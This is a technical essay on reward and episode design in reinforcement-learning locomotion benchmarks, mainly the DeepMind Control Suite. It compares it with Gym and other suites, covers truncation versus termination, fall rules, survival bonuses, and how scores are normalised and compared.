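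Sums have the advantage of being easier to break down. The return from a sum is the sum of the returns from its terms, so a researcher can say how many points came from speed and how many from staying up. Gymnasium reports the individual terms at every step for this purpose, as the Farama Foundation notes for Walker2d. The return from a product can't be divided this way because the factors determine the reward jointly. Sums also let researchers change priorities without rewriting the task. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper* returns separate rewards for forward speed, jumping height and control cost, and recovers the ordinary Hopper task with weights of 1, 0 and 0.001. A researcher who wants higher jumps can raise the weight on jumping height above 0. In Menlo's reward, some weights also change during training under a curriculum, a schedule that makes the task harder in stages.

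The steady slopes of a sum may matter most in practice. ManiSkill's developers replaced the humanoid's running product with

0.1 × (5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × sum of squared actions),

a formula that, according to a code comment, comes from another project's setup for training a humanoid to run with PPO, a common learning algorithm. Every extra metre per second adds 0.125, whatever the humanoid's posture. The file still contains versions of the tasks with the product, but they are commented out under a note about further testing. This suggests that the product was harder to use, although the file gives no training results for either. The replacement also gives up the fixed range: leaving effort aside, the reward passes 1 at 4 metres per second, even though the code files it under a "normalized" reward mode.

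For a benchmark, the product's fixed maximum and strictness probably justify its weaker guidance, provided that agents can still increase their reward from the starting position. Someone training a single robot cares less about a common scale than about a reward that responds to early progress, which favours a sum. Designers can also combine the two approaches, as in the walker's reward, which averages the posture scores and multiplies the result by a movement score.

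## Setting up the episode: fixed length and no early end

In the walker's run task, an agent receives a reward of 0.021 per step for lying flat and 0.167 for standing still. It can learn from this difference to get up only if the episode continues after a fall, as it always does in the Control Suite.

### An endless task measured over 1,000 steps

Nothing in the walker's task determines when the running should stop. Tassa and colleagues therefore define the objective as the average reward over unlimited time, which is the limit of

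(total reward up to time T) / T

as T grows. A slow start costs nothing under this objective. A walker that takes 200 steps to get off the floor and then runs perfectly forever has an average of 1.

Their agents maximise the discounted return instead, with a discount factor of

γ = e^(−h/τ),

where h is the length of a step and τ is a time constant, both in seconds. If a step lasts 0.025 seconds, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a τ of about 2.5 seconds. As γ approaches 1, the discounted return and the average reward favour the same policies.

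At lower values of γ, the discounted return and the average reward can favour different policies. In the walker's stand task, sitting upright on the floor earns 0.259 per step, which has a discounted value of 25.9 at γ = 0.99. Suppose that getting up took 200 steps without any reward and then earned 1 per step. Its discounted value would be 0.99^200 × 100 = 13.4, so staying seated would be better by that measure. At γ = 0.999, getting up would be worth 819 and sitting 259. Getting up has the higher average reward regardless of γ.

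Since nobody can run an endless episode, researchers measure performance over 1,000 steps. A walker that earns nothing for the first 200 steps and then earns the full reward of 1 per step scores 800, although its long-run average reward is 1 per step.

### What the environment returns on the last step

Besides the observation and the reward, a Control Suite environment returns a marker for the first, middle or last step and a discount of its own. This discount is separate from the agent's γ, and the agent multiplies the two when it trains its critic. In the simplest form of training, the critic's estimate for a state moves towards the target

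reward + γ × discount × estimated value of the next state.

Except in LQR, the suite returns a discount of 1 at every step, including the last. A discount of 1 on the last step marks a truncation, so the critic's target should include future reward as if the episode had continued. A discount of 0 would mark a termination and remove future reward from the target.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. On the last step of the episode, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the agent treats the truncation as a termination, it uses a target of 1 instead.

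This error also affects earlier steps, because each target depends on the estimate for the next state. A critic that could see the clock would learn a value of 100 × (1 − 0.99^k) with k steps left, which is 99 at 500 steps, 63 at 100 and 10 at 10. But the suite's observations don't include a clock. If the body looks the same at every step, the critic has to settle on one value V. One target in 1,000 leaves out the future, so on average

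V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V,

which gives V = 91. The error grows when episodes are shorter or γ is closer to 1:

| Steps per episode | Value learned with γ = 0.99 (correct: 100) | Value learned with γ = 0.999 (correct: 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 909 |

A walker that starts on the ground is more likely to be running than getting up when the time runs out, so the false targets mostly lower the estimates for running. This uneven error can change how the agent ranks its actions, while the ranking would stay correct if the agent undervalued every state by the same proportion.

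Gym made this mistake easy. Before version 0.26, each step returned a single "done" signal, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that this signal didn't distinguish termination from truncation. Gym recorded truncations in a separate information field, but the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* says most users treated the two endings as identical. The current interface returns a separate signal for each. Anyone who connects a Control Suite task to it has to report the last step as a truncation to avoid the same mistake.

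### Experiments on time limits

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested how much the mistake of treating a time limit as a termination matters. They trained two versions of PPO on Gym's Hopper and Walker2d, using ten random seeds and γ = 0.99. One version made this mistake, and the other still counted future value at the time limit, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. Training episodes stopped after 300 steps, while test episodes could last a million. The corrected version did significantly better on both tasks, even against standard PPO trained on 1,000-step episodes. On Hopper, 200-step training episodes were enough for the corrected agent to learn to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

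The same paper also covers tasks that end at a fixed time. In these tasks, the agent's input should include the remaining time, because the best action can depend on it. When given this input and a limit of 300 steps, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance but falling. This is the best behaviour for a 300-step task but useless for hopping indefinitely. Since the Control Suite's stated objective has no end, continuing to count future value fits it better than adding the remaining time to the input.

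Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the comparison with TD3, an algorithm that trains its critic on stored experience. They used versions of the Gym tasks in another simulator, PyBullet, and averaged ten runs per setting. Counting future value at the time limit helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily than the others. HalfCheetah has no fall condition, so its episodes always run to the limit, as in the Control Suite. Mishandling the last step is therefore probably a real risk for agents trained on the suite, even though it affects only one step in 1,000.

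### What a fall costs

When rewards are never negative, ending an episode early can only reduce the agent's total reward. For example, a walker running at the full target speed of 8 metres per second earns a reward of 1 per step. The next table gives the discounted value of its rewards after a fall, with γ = 0.99. The last two rows assume that the walker lies flat for a while, then instantly returns to full speed.

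| After the fall | Value of the future | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The episode terminates | 0 | 100 |
| The walker lies flat for good | 2.1 | 97.9 |
| It is running again after 100 steps | 37.9 | 62.1 |
| It is running again after 50 steps | 61.3 | 38.7 |

A walker that can't get up loses almost the same amount of reward from a fall with or without termination, because it earns so little lying down. Without termination, the agent can reduce the loss by getting up, and the faster it recovers, the more reward it earns. If a fall ends the episode, every fall reduces the return by 100 and the agent learns nothing about getting up.

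When rewards are negative, an agent can do better by ending the episode early. In Gym's Walker2d, a walker drifting backwards at 2 metres per second, with its joints at half torque, earns −1.0015 per step. Continuing like this has a discounted value of about −100, while falling ends the episode and makes the future value 0. An agent that hasn't yet learned to move forward could therefore learn to fall quickly. Control Suite tasks other than LQR avoid this problem because they have no negative rewards and don't end early.

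LQR has the opposite problem, because its episode terminates where the reward is highest. At γ = 0.99, staying just outside the termination threshold would earn a discounted return of nearly 100, while crossing it would give up all later reward, so in principle the best policy would avoid finishing the task. Tassa and colleagues use the termination as a stand-in for a system that keeps approaching the target without reaching it. The threshold is so small that a learning agent may rarely encounter the problem.

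### Paying a body to stay up

Designers of summed rewards often add a survival bonus, like the healthy bonus in Walker2d. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on training humanoids from human motion, gives two reasons for the bonus: it discourages ending the episode early and keeps the total reward positive. The agent also receives the bonus when it stands still.

Reda and colleagues measured this effect on PyBullet's Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and tested the resulting policies without the bonus. The default of 1 did best by a wide margin. With a bonus of 0, the walker tended to fall forward, and with 5 it balanced without taking a step.

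We can estimate how strongly a bonus favours standing by comparing two policies. One stands still forever, and the other moves forward at a constant speed for a number of steps, then falls and does not get up. The table gives the number of steps at which both have the same discounted value, with γ = 0.99 and control costs left out. The first three rows use Walker2d's formula. The last uses the Control Suite's run task, in which the fallen walker still receives a reward of 0.021 per step.

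| Reward | Moving at 1 m/s | Moving at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, bonus 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker2d, bonus 1 | 69 | 29 |
| Walker2d, bonus 5 | 178 | 98 |
| Control Suite run task | 87 | 38 |

With no bonus, even a single lunge earns more reward than standing. With a bonus of 5, a walker has to keep up 1 metre per second for 178 steps before trying to walk earns more than standing, and a policy early in training will usually fall long before that. This matches what Reda and colleagues observed at both extremes.

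The Control Suite has no separate survival bonus, but the walker's run task has a similar effect because it gives an upright walker at least one sixth of the maximum reward. This minimum equals the reward added by 1.6 metres per second of speed, compared with 1 metre per second for Walker2d's default bonus. The bounded design therefore leaves an incentive to stand still, but caps the gain at one sixth of the maximum return.

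A long planning horizon can strengthen the incentive to stay in place and collect the bonus. In one experiment by Pardo and colleagues, a hopper trained with γ = 1 and no information about time learned to do this.

### Learning without a fall rule

Without early termination, the task is harder at the start of training. An untrained walker that falls after 50 steps and can't get up spends the other 950 steps of the episode on the floor. If a fall ended the episode, the same 1,000 steps would give 20 short episodes, all near the upright position, and more of the data would be relevant to the skill. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a paper on teaching simulated characters to copy motion clips, compares the excess of data from fallen characters to class imbalance, where one kind of example far outnumbers the others in a training set.

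Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They compare the reward that a learning algorithm misses, in the worst case, with and without early ends. In a simple setting with a finite number of states and no randomness, missed reward without early ends is larger by a factor of at least

N / (N − F + 1),

where N is the number of states and F the number of forbidden ones. If 900 of 1,000 states count as fallen, the factor is 1,000/101, or about 10. But the proof assumes that a body can never leave the forbidden states once it has entered them. A walker that can get up violates this assumption, and the states on the floor are then part of what it needs to learn.

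Sun and colleagues also trained agents on Gym's Hopper, Walker and Humanoid tasks with and without early termination. They used TD3 and a variant with a memory of recent steps. Both learned to move with early termination, but neither succeeded without it on any of the bodies. However, the experiment also removed the survival bonus during training to make the two conditions comparable. With neither early termination nor the bonus, the reward favoured an upright body only through its effect on speed. The Control Suite's walker still earns reward for its posture after a fall, so the result probably overstates how hard it is to train without early termination there. The result may apply better to the humanoid, because its reward is a product of scores that is close to 0 when it is on the floor.

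The agents with early termination learned without a survival bonus, whereas Reda and colleagues found the bonus necessary. The simulators and reward formulas differ, so how large a bonus an agent needs probably depends on the penalties the bonus has to offset.

Ending an episode when an agent falls can also prevent it from learning to recover. In *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a humanoid had to copy a 500-step movement but often started from a fallen position. When the tracking rule ended episodes immediately, they lasted one step throughout training. Allowing 3 seconds (150 steps) before termination raised their length to about 150 steps, but the robot still didn't stand up. It stood up and followed the movement only when training combined the extra time with rewards for height and body orientation. Without the height reward, it tracked part of the movement but never recovered, and without the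 orientation reward, training collapsed. Learning to recover took about 16,000 training iterations, compared with 2,500 for tracking alone.

The experiment covers one movement on one robot, but it is directly relevant to the Control Suite's design. The suite gives a fallen walker plenty of time and rewards it for height and uprightness, which is similar to what worked in the experiment. The sixfold increase in training also shows roughly how much more training can be needed when recovery is required.

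Other researchers have tried compromises between fixed-length episodes and immediate termination. In *Stubborn* (2026), the episode ends with a fixed probability p at each step while the humanoid's tracking error exceeds a limit. This gives the humanoid an average of 1/p steps to recover, or 150 steps if p = 1/150. If p is too high, the rule is almost the same as immediate termination. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) describes a rule that ends the episode only when the robot's centre of mass hasn't risen for 2 seconds. This gives the robot time to get up while reducing the amount of data from robots that just lie there.

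These rules all need settings that the Control Suite avoids, and the right rule depends on whether recovery is part of the task. For a walking humanoid, *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the limit at a root height of 60 centimetres above the lowest foot contact and calls early termination necessary to keep the agent out of states it can't recover from. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) includes falling and getting up in its task, so it drops the usual height and collision rules and ends episodes only at excessive joint or body velocities.

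A termination penalty also needs tuning. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoids, replaces a hand-tuned penalty with one based on the critic's value estimates. On a stand-up task with five seeds, this led to fewer bad terminations and more consistent results. The same setting worked across all the workflow's tasks.

Fall rules can also serve as a curriculum. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the episode ends if the robot's foot leaves its place on the board. The robot therefore has to learn a stable stance before it can collect reward for moving the board, although the environment never changes. The paper bases its account of which rules mattered most on observations during development, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

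Training mostly near the upright position can leave an agent unprepared for other states. Reda and colleagues trained walkers from a narrow range of starting poses, then tested them on a wider one drawn from half the full range of each joint. Their average return fell from 2,459 to 199. Walkers trained on the wider range averaged 1,793 on it, which made them far more robust, though they scored lower than the first group did from its usual starting poses. The Control Suite also varies its starting states, and the hopper begins in a random configuration. A strict fall rule could end some of those episodes almost immediately.

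### Two kinds of task in MuJoCo Playground

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for training robots on graphics processors, with 26 tasks ported from the Control Suite and new tasks for real robots. The changes listed for the ported tasks affect the physics, such as longer time steps and limits on the number of contacts, and none adds a rule that ends the episode when a body falls.

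For their own robots, the developers let episodes end early. In the joystick tasks, in which a robot follows commands for speed and turning, the episode ends if the robot turns upside down. These tasks simulate contact only for the feet. This reduces computation, but a fallen robot's trunk could pass through the floor, so data from after a fall would be of little use. The fall-recovery task for the four-legged Go1 starts from arbitrary fallen positions, so the developers use a full collision model there. They first train it with a rule that ends the episode when the robot's power use exceeds 400 watts. For handstands, they gradually lower this limit to 200 watts so that termination protects the motors.

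The robot tasks use weighted sums with a penalty for termination, but the code raises any negative total to 0. As in the Control Suite, the agent therefore can't escape negative rewards by falling. Since the penalty is part of the sum, it can remove at most the reward for the final step, so most of what the agent loses by falling is future reward. A drawback of the clipping is that all behaviours with a negative total receive a reward of 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish better ones from worse ones.

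Tassa is an author of both the Control Suite and MuJoCo Playground, so the difference probably reflects the purpose of the tasks. A robot that follows a joystick needs to learn quickly how to stay on its feet, and engineers can train recovery separately. MotrixLab, by contrast, adds a fall rule to a benchmark. Its version of the humanoid tasks ends the episode when the head drops below 0.7 metres, half the standing height, or when the torso tilts more than about 78 degrees. The agent never has to get up from the floor, so a high return is weaker evidence of its abilities than the same return in the original suite.

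## Reading and comparing the scores

Dividing a Control Suite return by 1,000 gives the average reward per step, so a return of 500 means an average reward of 0.5 in any task. The average doesn't show how the reward varied within or between episodes, or how close the agent came to the best score possible with its body.

### What a score of 500 can mean

Even in the cheetah's run task, where only forward speed counts, up to 10 metres per second, very different runs can produce the same score:

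| Behaviour | Return | Net distance, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at 5 m/s throughout | 500 | 1 |
| Runs at 10 m/s for 500 steps, then stops | 500 | 1 |
| Runs at 20 m/s for 500 steps, then stops | 500 | 2 |
| Runs forward at 10 m/s for 500 steps, then backward at 10 m/s | 500 | 0 |

A cheetah that earns 500 points and then runs back to the start keeps them, because its reward never goes below 0. In Gym's Walker2d, running back would cancel the earlier forward reward. The average over several episodes can also be 500 if the cheetah runs perfectly in half of them and never moves forward in the rest.

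Scores are harder to interpret when the reward combines several requirements. In the walker's run task, an upright walker moving at 4 metres per second scores 583 points. A walker also scores 583 if it runs at the full 8 metres per second in a deep crouch, with its torso vertical but only 0.84 metres up. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record height and speed separately or watch the run.

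Scores on sparse tasks are easier to interpret because the return is the number of steps spent in the goal region. In the ball-in-cup task, Tassa and colleagues report a mean of 984.5 for DDPG, an actor-critic learning algorithm. The ball was therefore outside the cup for an average of 15.5 of the 1,000 steps.

### Does 167.9 mean that the humanoid is standing?

After 100 million training steps, DDPG's mean score on the humanoid's run task was 167.9. A humanoid that stands perfectly, without moving forward or using any torque, would score 166.7, or one sixth of the maximum. The similar scores suggest that DDPG had learned to stand but not to run.

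But other behaviour could produce the same mean. If the humanoid scored 504 in a third of the episodes and nothing in the others, the mean would be 168. An upright humanoid would need a speed of about 4 metres per second to score that much, before any deduction for effort. Standing also takes some torque, which lowers the score. At half torque in every joint, perfect standing scores 158.

DDPG's mean of 642.6 on the stand task makes perfect standing look less likely, since even agents trained specifically to stand fell well short of the full reward. The comparison isn't exact, because the stand task also requires the humanoid to keep still and the run task doesn't.

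The spread of the scores would help, but the published figure is ambiguous. Tassa and colleagues trained DDPG with 15 random seeds, meaning 15 separate runs with different initial network weights, and evaluated each for 100 episodes. They give a standard error of 4.1 for the run task. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, so its meaning depends on what they counted:

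- With 15 seeds, the standard deviation is 4.1 × √15, or about 16, and most runs scored near the value for standing.
- With 1,500 episodes, it is 4.1 × √1,500, or about 159, and many episodes scored far above or below that value.

The paper's text describes standard errors across seeds, while the table caption mentions 100 episodes per seed. For DDPG, the standard errors seem more likely to have been computed over episodes. Its standard error on the walker's run task is 0.4. If this were across seeds, the standard deviation of 15 separate training runs would be only 1.5 points.

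The same method can't apply to the whole table. For an agent that learned sparse cart-pole swing-up from images, the standard error is 56.6 with five seeds. If that were calculated over 500 episodes, the standard deviation would be 1,266, but scores between 0 and 1,000 can't have a standard deviation much above 500. This check is possible only because the scores have a fixed range.

The mean of 167.9 is therefore consistent with standing but doesn't prove it. A histogram of the episode scores would distinguish steady standing from a mixture of running and falling, and a video would confirm which one occurred.

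### The highest score a body can reach

Few agents can score exactly 1,000, because most tasks start away from the goal. If a body needs T steps to reach the goal and earns an average reward of r per step on the way, its best possible return is roughly

1,000 − T × (1 − r).

The cart-and-pole domain shows the effect of the starting position. The table gives mean scores after 24 hours of training for DDPG, A3C and D4PG, three algorithms that Tassa and colleagues tested. A3C collects experience with 32 parallel workers, and D4PG extends DDPG with 32 parallel actors and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns.

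| Task | A3C | DDPG | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balance | 999.0 | 980.2 | 982.7 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 881.4 | 855.6 | 836.1 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 98.8 | 818.6 | 814.9 |
| Acrobot swing-up | 64.7 | 149.8 | 531.1 |
| Acrobot swing-up, sparse | 0.3 | 8.5 | 415.9 |

The cart and the pole are the same in the first two tasks, but A3C scores 118 points less when the pole starts hanging down. Much of this gap probably comes from the time the swing-up takes. In the pendulum task, the motor has only a sixth of the torque needed to lift the pole from horizontal, so it has to swing the pole back and forth several times. DDPG and D4PG differ by less than 4 points on this task, which suggests both are near the highest achievable score. But D4PG averaged 836.2 in the evaluation after 100 million steps, so the highest achievable score must be somewhat above 819.

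DeepMind's researchers have given two accounts of how low a good score can be. In their 2020 paper on the wider dm_control package, they accept that 1,000 is usually out of reach, but write that scores outside the range from 800 to 1,000 "can be confidently said to be sub-optimal". In 2018, however, Tassa and colleagues attributed D4PG's failure to exceed 600 on the acrobot partly to the time needed to swing it up, and thought D4PG was probably performing close to the upper bound. If they were right, even the best possible acrobot controller would count as sub-optimal under the 2020 rule.

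The published means don't settle the disagreement. D4PG's mean on the ordinary acrobot task was 297.6 after 100 million steps and 531.1 after 24 hours, both below 600. The figure of 600 may come from the learning curves, which show medians. A few failed runs lower a mean much more than a median. On the sparse task, the mean of 415.9 could come from an acrobot that always reaches the goal region after 584 steps, or from one that reaches it after 400 steps in seven episodes out of ten and never reaches it in the other three.

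By the formula above, a limit of 600 would require 400 unrewarded steps, or 500 steps with an average reward of 0.2. Researchers could test the 2018 estimate by optimising the swing-up directly in the simulator from many starting positions. If the optimised swing-ups averaged well above 600, the estimate would be wrong. Until then, the rule of 800 is safest for tasks where the body can reach the goal in fewer than 200 steps.

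In the 2018 results, no agent's mean score reached 800 in either evaluation on 6 of the 28 tasks: the two acrobot tasks, the two swimmer tasks, hopper hop and humanoid run. These scores could reflect weak agents, a long time needed to reach the goal, or a target speed that the body can't reach, and each explanation implies a different maximum achievable score.

An agent that scores above 800 may still be learning. After 100 million steps, D4PG had nearly the same mean score on the pendulum (836.2) and the walker's run task (839.7). After 24 hours of training, the pendulum score was 21 points lower and the walker score was 52 points higher. The pendulum agent was probably near its limit when the walker agent could still improve.

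Tasks with the same maximum score can also differ in difficulty. DDPG averaged 976.3 on the walker's walk task and 0.6 on a task in which an arm has to bring a ball to a target. Raising the ball score from 0.6 to 100 might require a better algorithm, while raising the walk score from 800 to 900 might only require more training. An average over both tasks gives these improvements almost the same weight.

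### How researchers put scores on a common scale

Researchers often want one number for an agent's performance across many tasks. For Control Suite tasks they can divide every return by 1,000, but Gym's locomotion tasks have no maximum to divide by. The usual solution is to choose two reference scores for each task and calculate

normalised score = (score − random score) / (reference score − random score).

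The random score is what an agent earns by choosing random actions. An agent at that level gets 0, one at the reference level gets 1, and one above the reference level gets more than 1.

In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) test a robot-control learning algorithm of the same name on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators. They use several kinds of reference score, and the next table shows which score counts as 1 in most of their benchmarks. IsaacLab is a robot simulator from Nvidia, HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a humanoid robot, and MyoSuite simulates human muscles.

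| Benchmark | Score that counts as 1 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 1,000 | Theoretical maximum |
| Gym locomotion | 4,075 (Hopper) to 18,165 (HalfCheetah) | TD7, an earlier algorithm, after 5 million steps |
| IsaacLab | 30 to 10,000 | Long training runs of FlashSAC itself |
| MuJoCo Playground humanoids | 40 | Training runs that had levelled off |
| HumanoidBench | 700 to 12,000 | Success thresholds set by the benchmark's developers |
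| ManiSkill and MyoSuite | 100 | Success rate in per cent |

A score of 0.9 means something different in each row. In the Control Suite, it is 90% of a limit that no agent can exceed. In Gym, it is 90% of the way from a random agent's score to TD7's. In IsaacLab, it is relative to one of the algorithms under test, so a researcher testing a different algorithm would probably choose a different reference.

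Kim and colleagues normalise Walker2d returns using a random score of 2.791 and a reference score of 7,397. The walker that stands still at half torque has a return of 998.5, which gives a normalised score of 0.13. Standing happens to score similarly in the Control Suite's run task, where a perfectly standing walker gets 0.17. But a Walker2d agent that averages 8 metres per second gets about 1.22, above the Control Suite's maximum of 1.

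The choice of reference score can change which agent ranks first. Suppose agent A is better on Walker2d and agent B is better on Hopper. For Hopper, Kim and colleagues use a random score of 18.791 and a reference score of 4,075. The last column of the table lowers the Walker2d reference score to 5,000, as if it came from a weaker agent, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Agent | Walker2d | Hopper | Plain average | Average with TD7 references | Average with Walker2d reference of 5,000 |
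|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 2,500 | 4,250 | 0.711 | 0.906 |
| B | 4,800 | 3,300 | 4,050 | 0.729 | 0.884 |

Agent B beats A with the TD7 references but loses to it with the weaker one, although neither agent has changed. A leads by 1,200 points on Walker2d, and B leads by 800 on Hopper. Normalising divides each lead by the gap between the reference and the random score, so a lower reference makes a task count for more. A comes first whenever the gap for Walker2d is less than 1.5 times the gap for Hopper, which happens with any Walker2d reference below about 6,087.

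Dividing every score by 1,000 prevents researchers from choosing references that favour their own agent, but it still gives tasks unequal influence. If 600 is the acrobot's limit, a perfect acrobot agent adds only 0.6 to the sum of normalised scores, while a perfect cart-pole balancer adds nearly 1. Suppose one agent scores 540 on the acrobot and 850 on balancing, and another scores 450 and 950. Dividing both tasks' scores by 1,000 gives the second agent the higher average, 0.70 against 0.695. Dividing the acrobot scores by 600 instead gives the first agent the higher average, 0.875 against 0.85.

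An average score also depends on which tasks it includes. Tassa and colleagues averaged over the suite's benchmark tasks in 2018. Kim and colleagues use ten tasks for agents that observe positions and velocities directly: four with the dog, three with the humanoid and three with a cart-pole or a pendulum. The dog tasks, which were added to the suite later, make up 40% of their average.

Some researchers also average scores over training time. In *WarpSAC*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) modify FlashSAC and compare the two algorithms by the area under the learning curve, which plots normalised score against training steps. They report a gain of 4.5% over nine environments with limited simulated experience, and 23.1% over fourteen where many simulations run in parallel.

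The area under a learning curve can be larger because the agent learns faster, finishes with a higher score, or both. Suppose two agents' scores rise in a straight line from 0 to 900 and then level off. If one reaches 900 after a tenth of the training and the other after half of it, their average scores over all of training are 855 and 675. The first agent's area is 27% larger, even though their final scores are the same. Readers need the final score to judge the finished controller, but they may care more about the area if they are paying for simulation time.

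### Means and interquartile means

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean over the plain mean. This is the average of the normalised scores pooled from all tasks and seeds, after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. It is less sensitive to outliers than the plain mean and uses more of the data than the median.

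When rewards are open-ended, this protects against a task where one agent scores several times the reference. Dividing by 1,000 already rules out such scores in the Control Suite, so the main effect there is at the lower end, where some runs fail completely.

The 2018 results show the effect. Tassa and colleagues published a mean for each task rather than a score for each run, so the calculation below drops the seven lowest and seven highest of the 28 task means measured after 100 million steps.

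| Algorithm | Mean | Interquartile mean of the task scores |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 641 | 735 |
| D4PG | 830 | 912 |

Both algorithms score higher on the second measure, but their order is the same. For D4PG, this measure drops the seven lowest scores, which are on the acrobot, swimmer, hop, humanoid run and cheetah tasks. D4PG has the most room to improve on these tasks. For DDPG, the measure drops the ball-carrying task and sparse cart-pole swing-up, where DDPG scored 0.6 and 4.5 and D4PG scored 895.9 and 808.4. These two tasks alone account for about a third of the gap between the plain means.

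The mean and the interquartile mean can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent scores 950 on six tasks and 0 on two others, while a second agent scores 900 on all eight. The first has a mean of 712.5 and an interquartile mean of 950, and the second has 900 for both. The first agent therefore ranks higher by interquartile mean, even though it fails completely on a quarter of the tasks.

Ignoring failures may give a fairer picture of a typical run if they come from a few unlucky seeds, but when an algorithm fails on the same tasks every time, those failures are part of the result. It therefore makes sense to report both measures for a bounded benchmark, along with the score for each task.

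The shaded band around a learning curve represents different things in different papers. Tassa and colleagues show the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the seeds, Kim and colleagues show a 95% confidence interval, and Wu and colleagues show the standard deviation. The percentiles and the standard deviation describe how much individual runs differ, while the confidence interval describes the uncertainty of the average. With five seeds, the standard error of a mean is 0.45 times the standard deviation, so a narrower band in one paper doesn't necessarily mean its algorithm is more reliable.

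### When many agents score above 900

After 100 million steps, D4PG averaged more than 900 on 15 of the 28 tasks. Its scores on those tasks were a combined 403 points below the maximum, so an agent that scored 1,000 on all 15 would raise the average over the suite by only 14 points. The other 13 tasks accounted for more than 90% of the possible improvement, so they would determine the result of almost any comparison with a stronger agent.

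A ceiling on scores can complicate a comparison, as experiments by Wu and colleagues show. They varied the number of blocks, or groups of layers, in the neural networks of FlashSAC and WarpSAC. With one block, WarpSAC scored 924 on the humanoid's walk task, compared with 627 for FlashSAC. With more blocks, the gap narrowed on this task, which they call saturated, but remained visible on harder HumanoidBench tasks.

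The gap may be narrowing because WarpSAC's method helps less when the network is larger. But once the weaker agent scores more than 900, no method can add 100 points, so even a useful improvement would look small. The harder tasks are better evidence because both agents still have room to improve.

For sparse tasks, researchers can recover some detail by counting the points an agent missed. An agent with 990 points spends 10 steps outside the goal region, and one with 980 spends 20. The scores differ by about 1%, but the first agent reaches the goal in half the time if both stay there afterwards. This works only until the agents approach the shortest possible time, when small differences in starting position may matter more than skill.

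Counting missed points can't distinguish two cheetahs that both run faster than the target of 10 metres per second, because both earn the full reward. In Gym's HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a control cost. The reference score of 18,165 used by Kim and colleagues therefore corresponds to an average speed of more than 18 metres per second over 1,000 steps. The Control Suite's cheetah is a different model and may not be able to run that fast. If it did, it would earn the same reward as at 10 metres per second.

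## Training agents when every task has the same reward scale

A fixed maximum reward limits the range of values that an agent's critic has to predict. Researchers can set up the critic for that range once and use the same settings on every task. The benefit may be smaller for newer agents, some of which rescale rewards themselves.

### The limit on the critic's values

In every Control Suite task except LQR, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the discounted return from any state under any policy lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The upper limit is the return from earning 1 at every step forever, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. If a critic estimates a value of 130 or −5 for a walker, a researcher can tell that the estimate is wrong without watching the walker move.

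Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that FlashSAC builds on, needs slightly wider limits on its critic's estimates. These estimates also include a term for how random the agent's actions are, so a correct estimate can fall outside the range from 0 to 100.

In the Gym tasks, the range depends on what the agent can do. The next table assumes each behaviour continues forever, with γ = 0.99. The HalfCheetah row uses the reference score of 18,165 from Kim and colleagues, spread evenly over 1,000 steps.

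| Behaviour | Reward per step | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, full reward in any task | 1 | 100 |
| Walker2d, standing still at half torque | 0.9985 | 99.9 |
| Walker2d, running at 3 m/s | 3.994 | 399 |
| Walker2d, running at 6 m/s | 6.994 | 699 |
| Walker2d, running backwards at 3 m/s | −2.006 | −201 |
| HalfCheetah, at the reference score | 18.165 | 1,817 |

Values also rise during training in the Control Suite, but the researcher knows their upper limit in advance. This limit depends on the discount factor and is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

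### One grid of values for 28 tasks

The 2018 benchmark used this limit most directly in D4PG, whose critic outputs 101 probabilities instead of the single number that DDPG's critic outputs. Each probability belongs to a fixed value, and Tassa and colleagues spaced these values 3 apart, from −150 to 150, for every task. The critic's estimate is the probability-weighted average of the values, so it can fall between two of them. For example, the critic can represent 100 by giving 99 a probability of two thirds and 102 a probability of one third.

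This grid is wider than the benchmark tasks require. Only 35 of the 101 values are needed to cover returns from 0 to 100. Of the rest, 50 are negative and 16 are above 102. A grid from 0 to 100 with the same number of values would have had a spacing of 1.

The same grid would not work for Walker2d, where a walker that sustains just over 0.5 metres per second already has a discounted value above 150. The critic would give the top value to both a slow walk and a fast run, so the agent couldn't learn from it that running is better. A grid from −2,000 to 2,000 would cover the HalfCheetah reference score, but with 101 values its spacing would be 40.

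Tassa and colleagues also used one set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, for each algorithm across all tasks. They selected these with a simple grid search. For DDPG, they tried discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 and learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.00001, and settled on 0.99 and 0.0001. D4PG used most of DDPG's settings and still scored above 900 on more than half of the tasks. Tassa and colleagues note that tuning for individual tasks could have raised the scores further.

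The common reward scale probably helped one set of hyperparameters work on so many tasks. The benchmark has no version with reward scales that differ between tasks, so it can't be used to confirm this.

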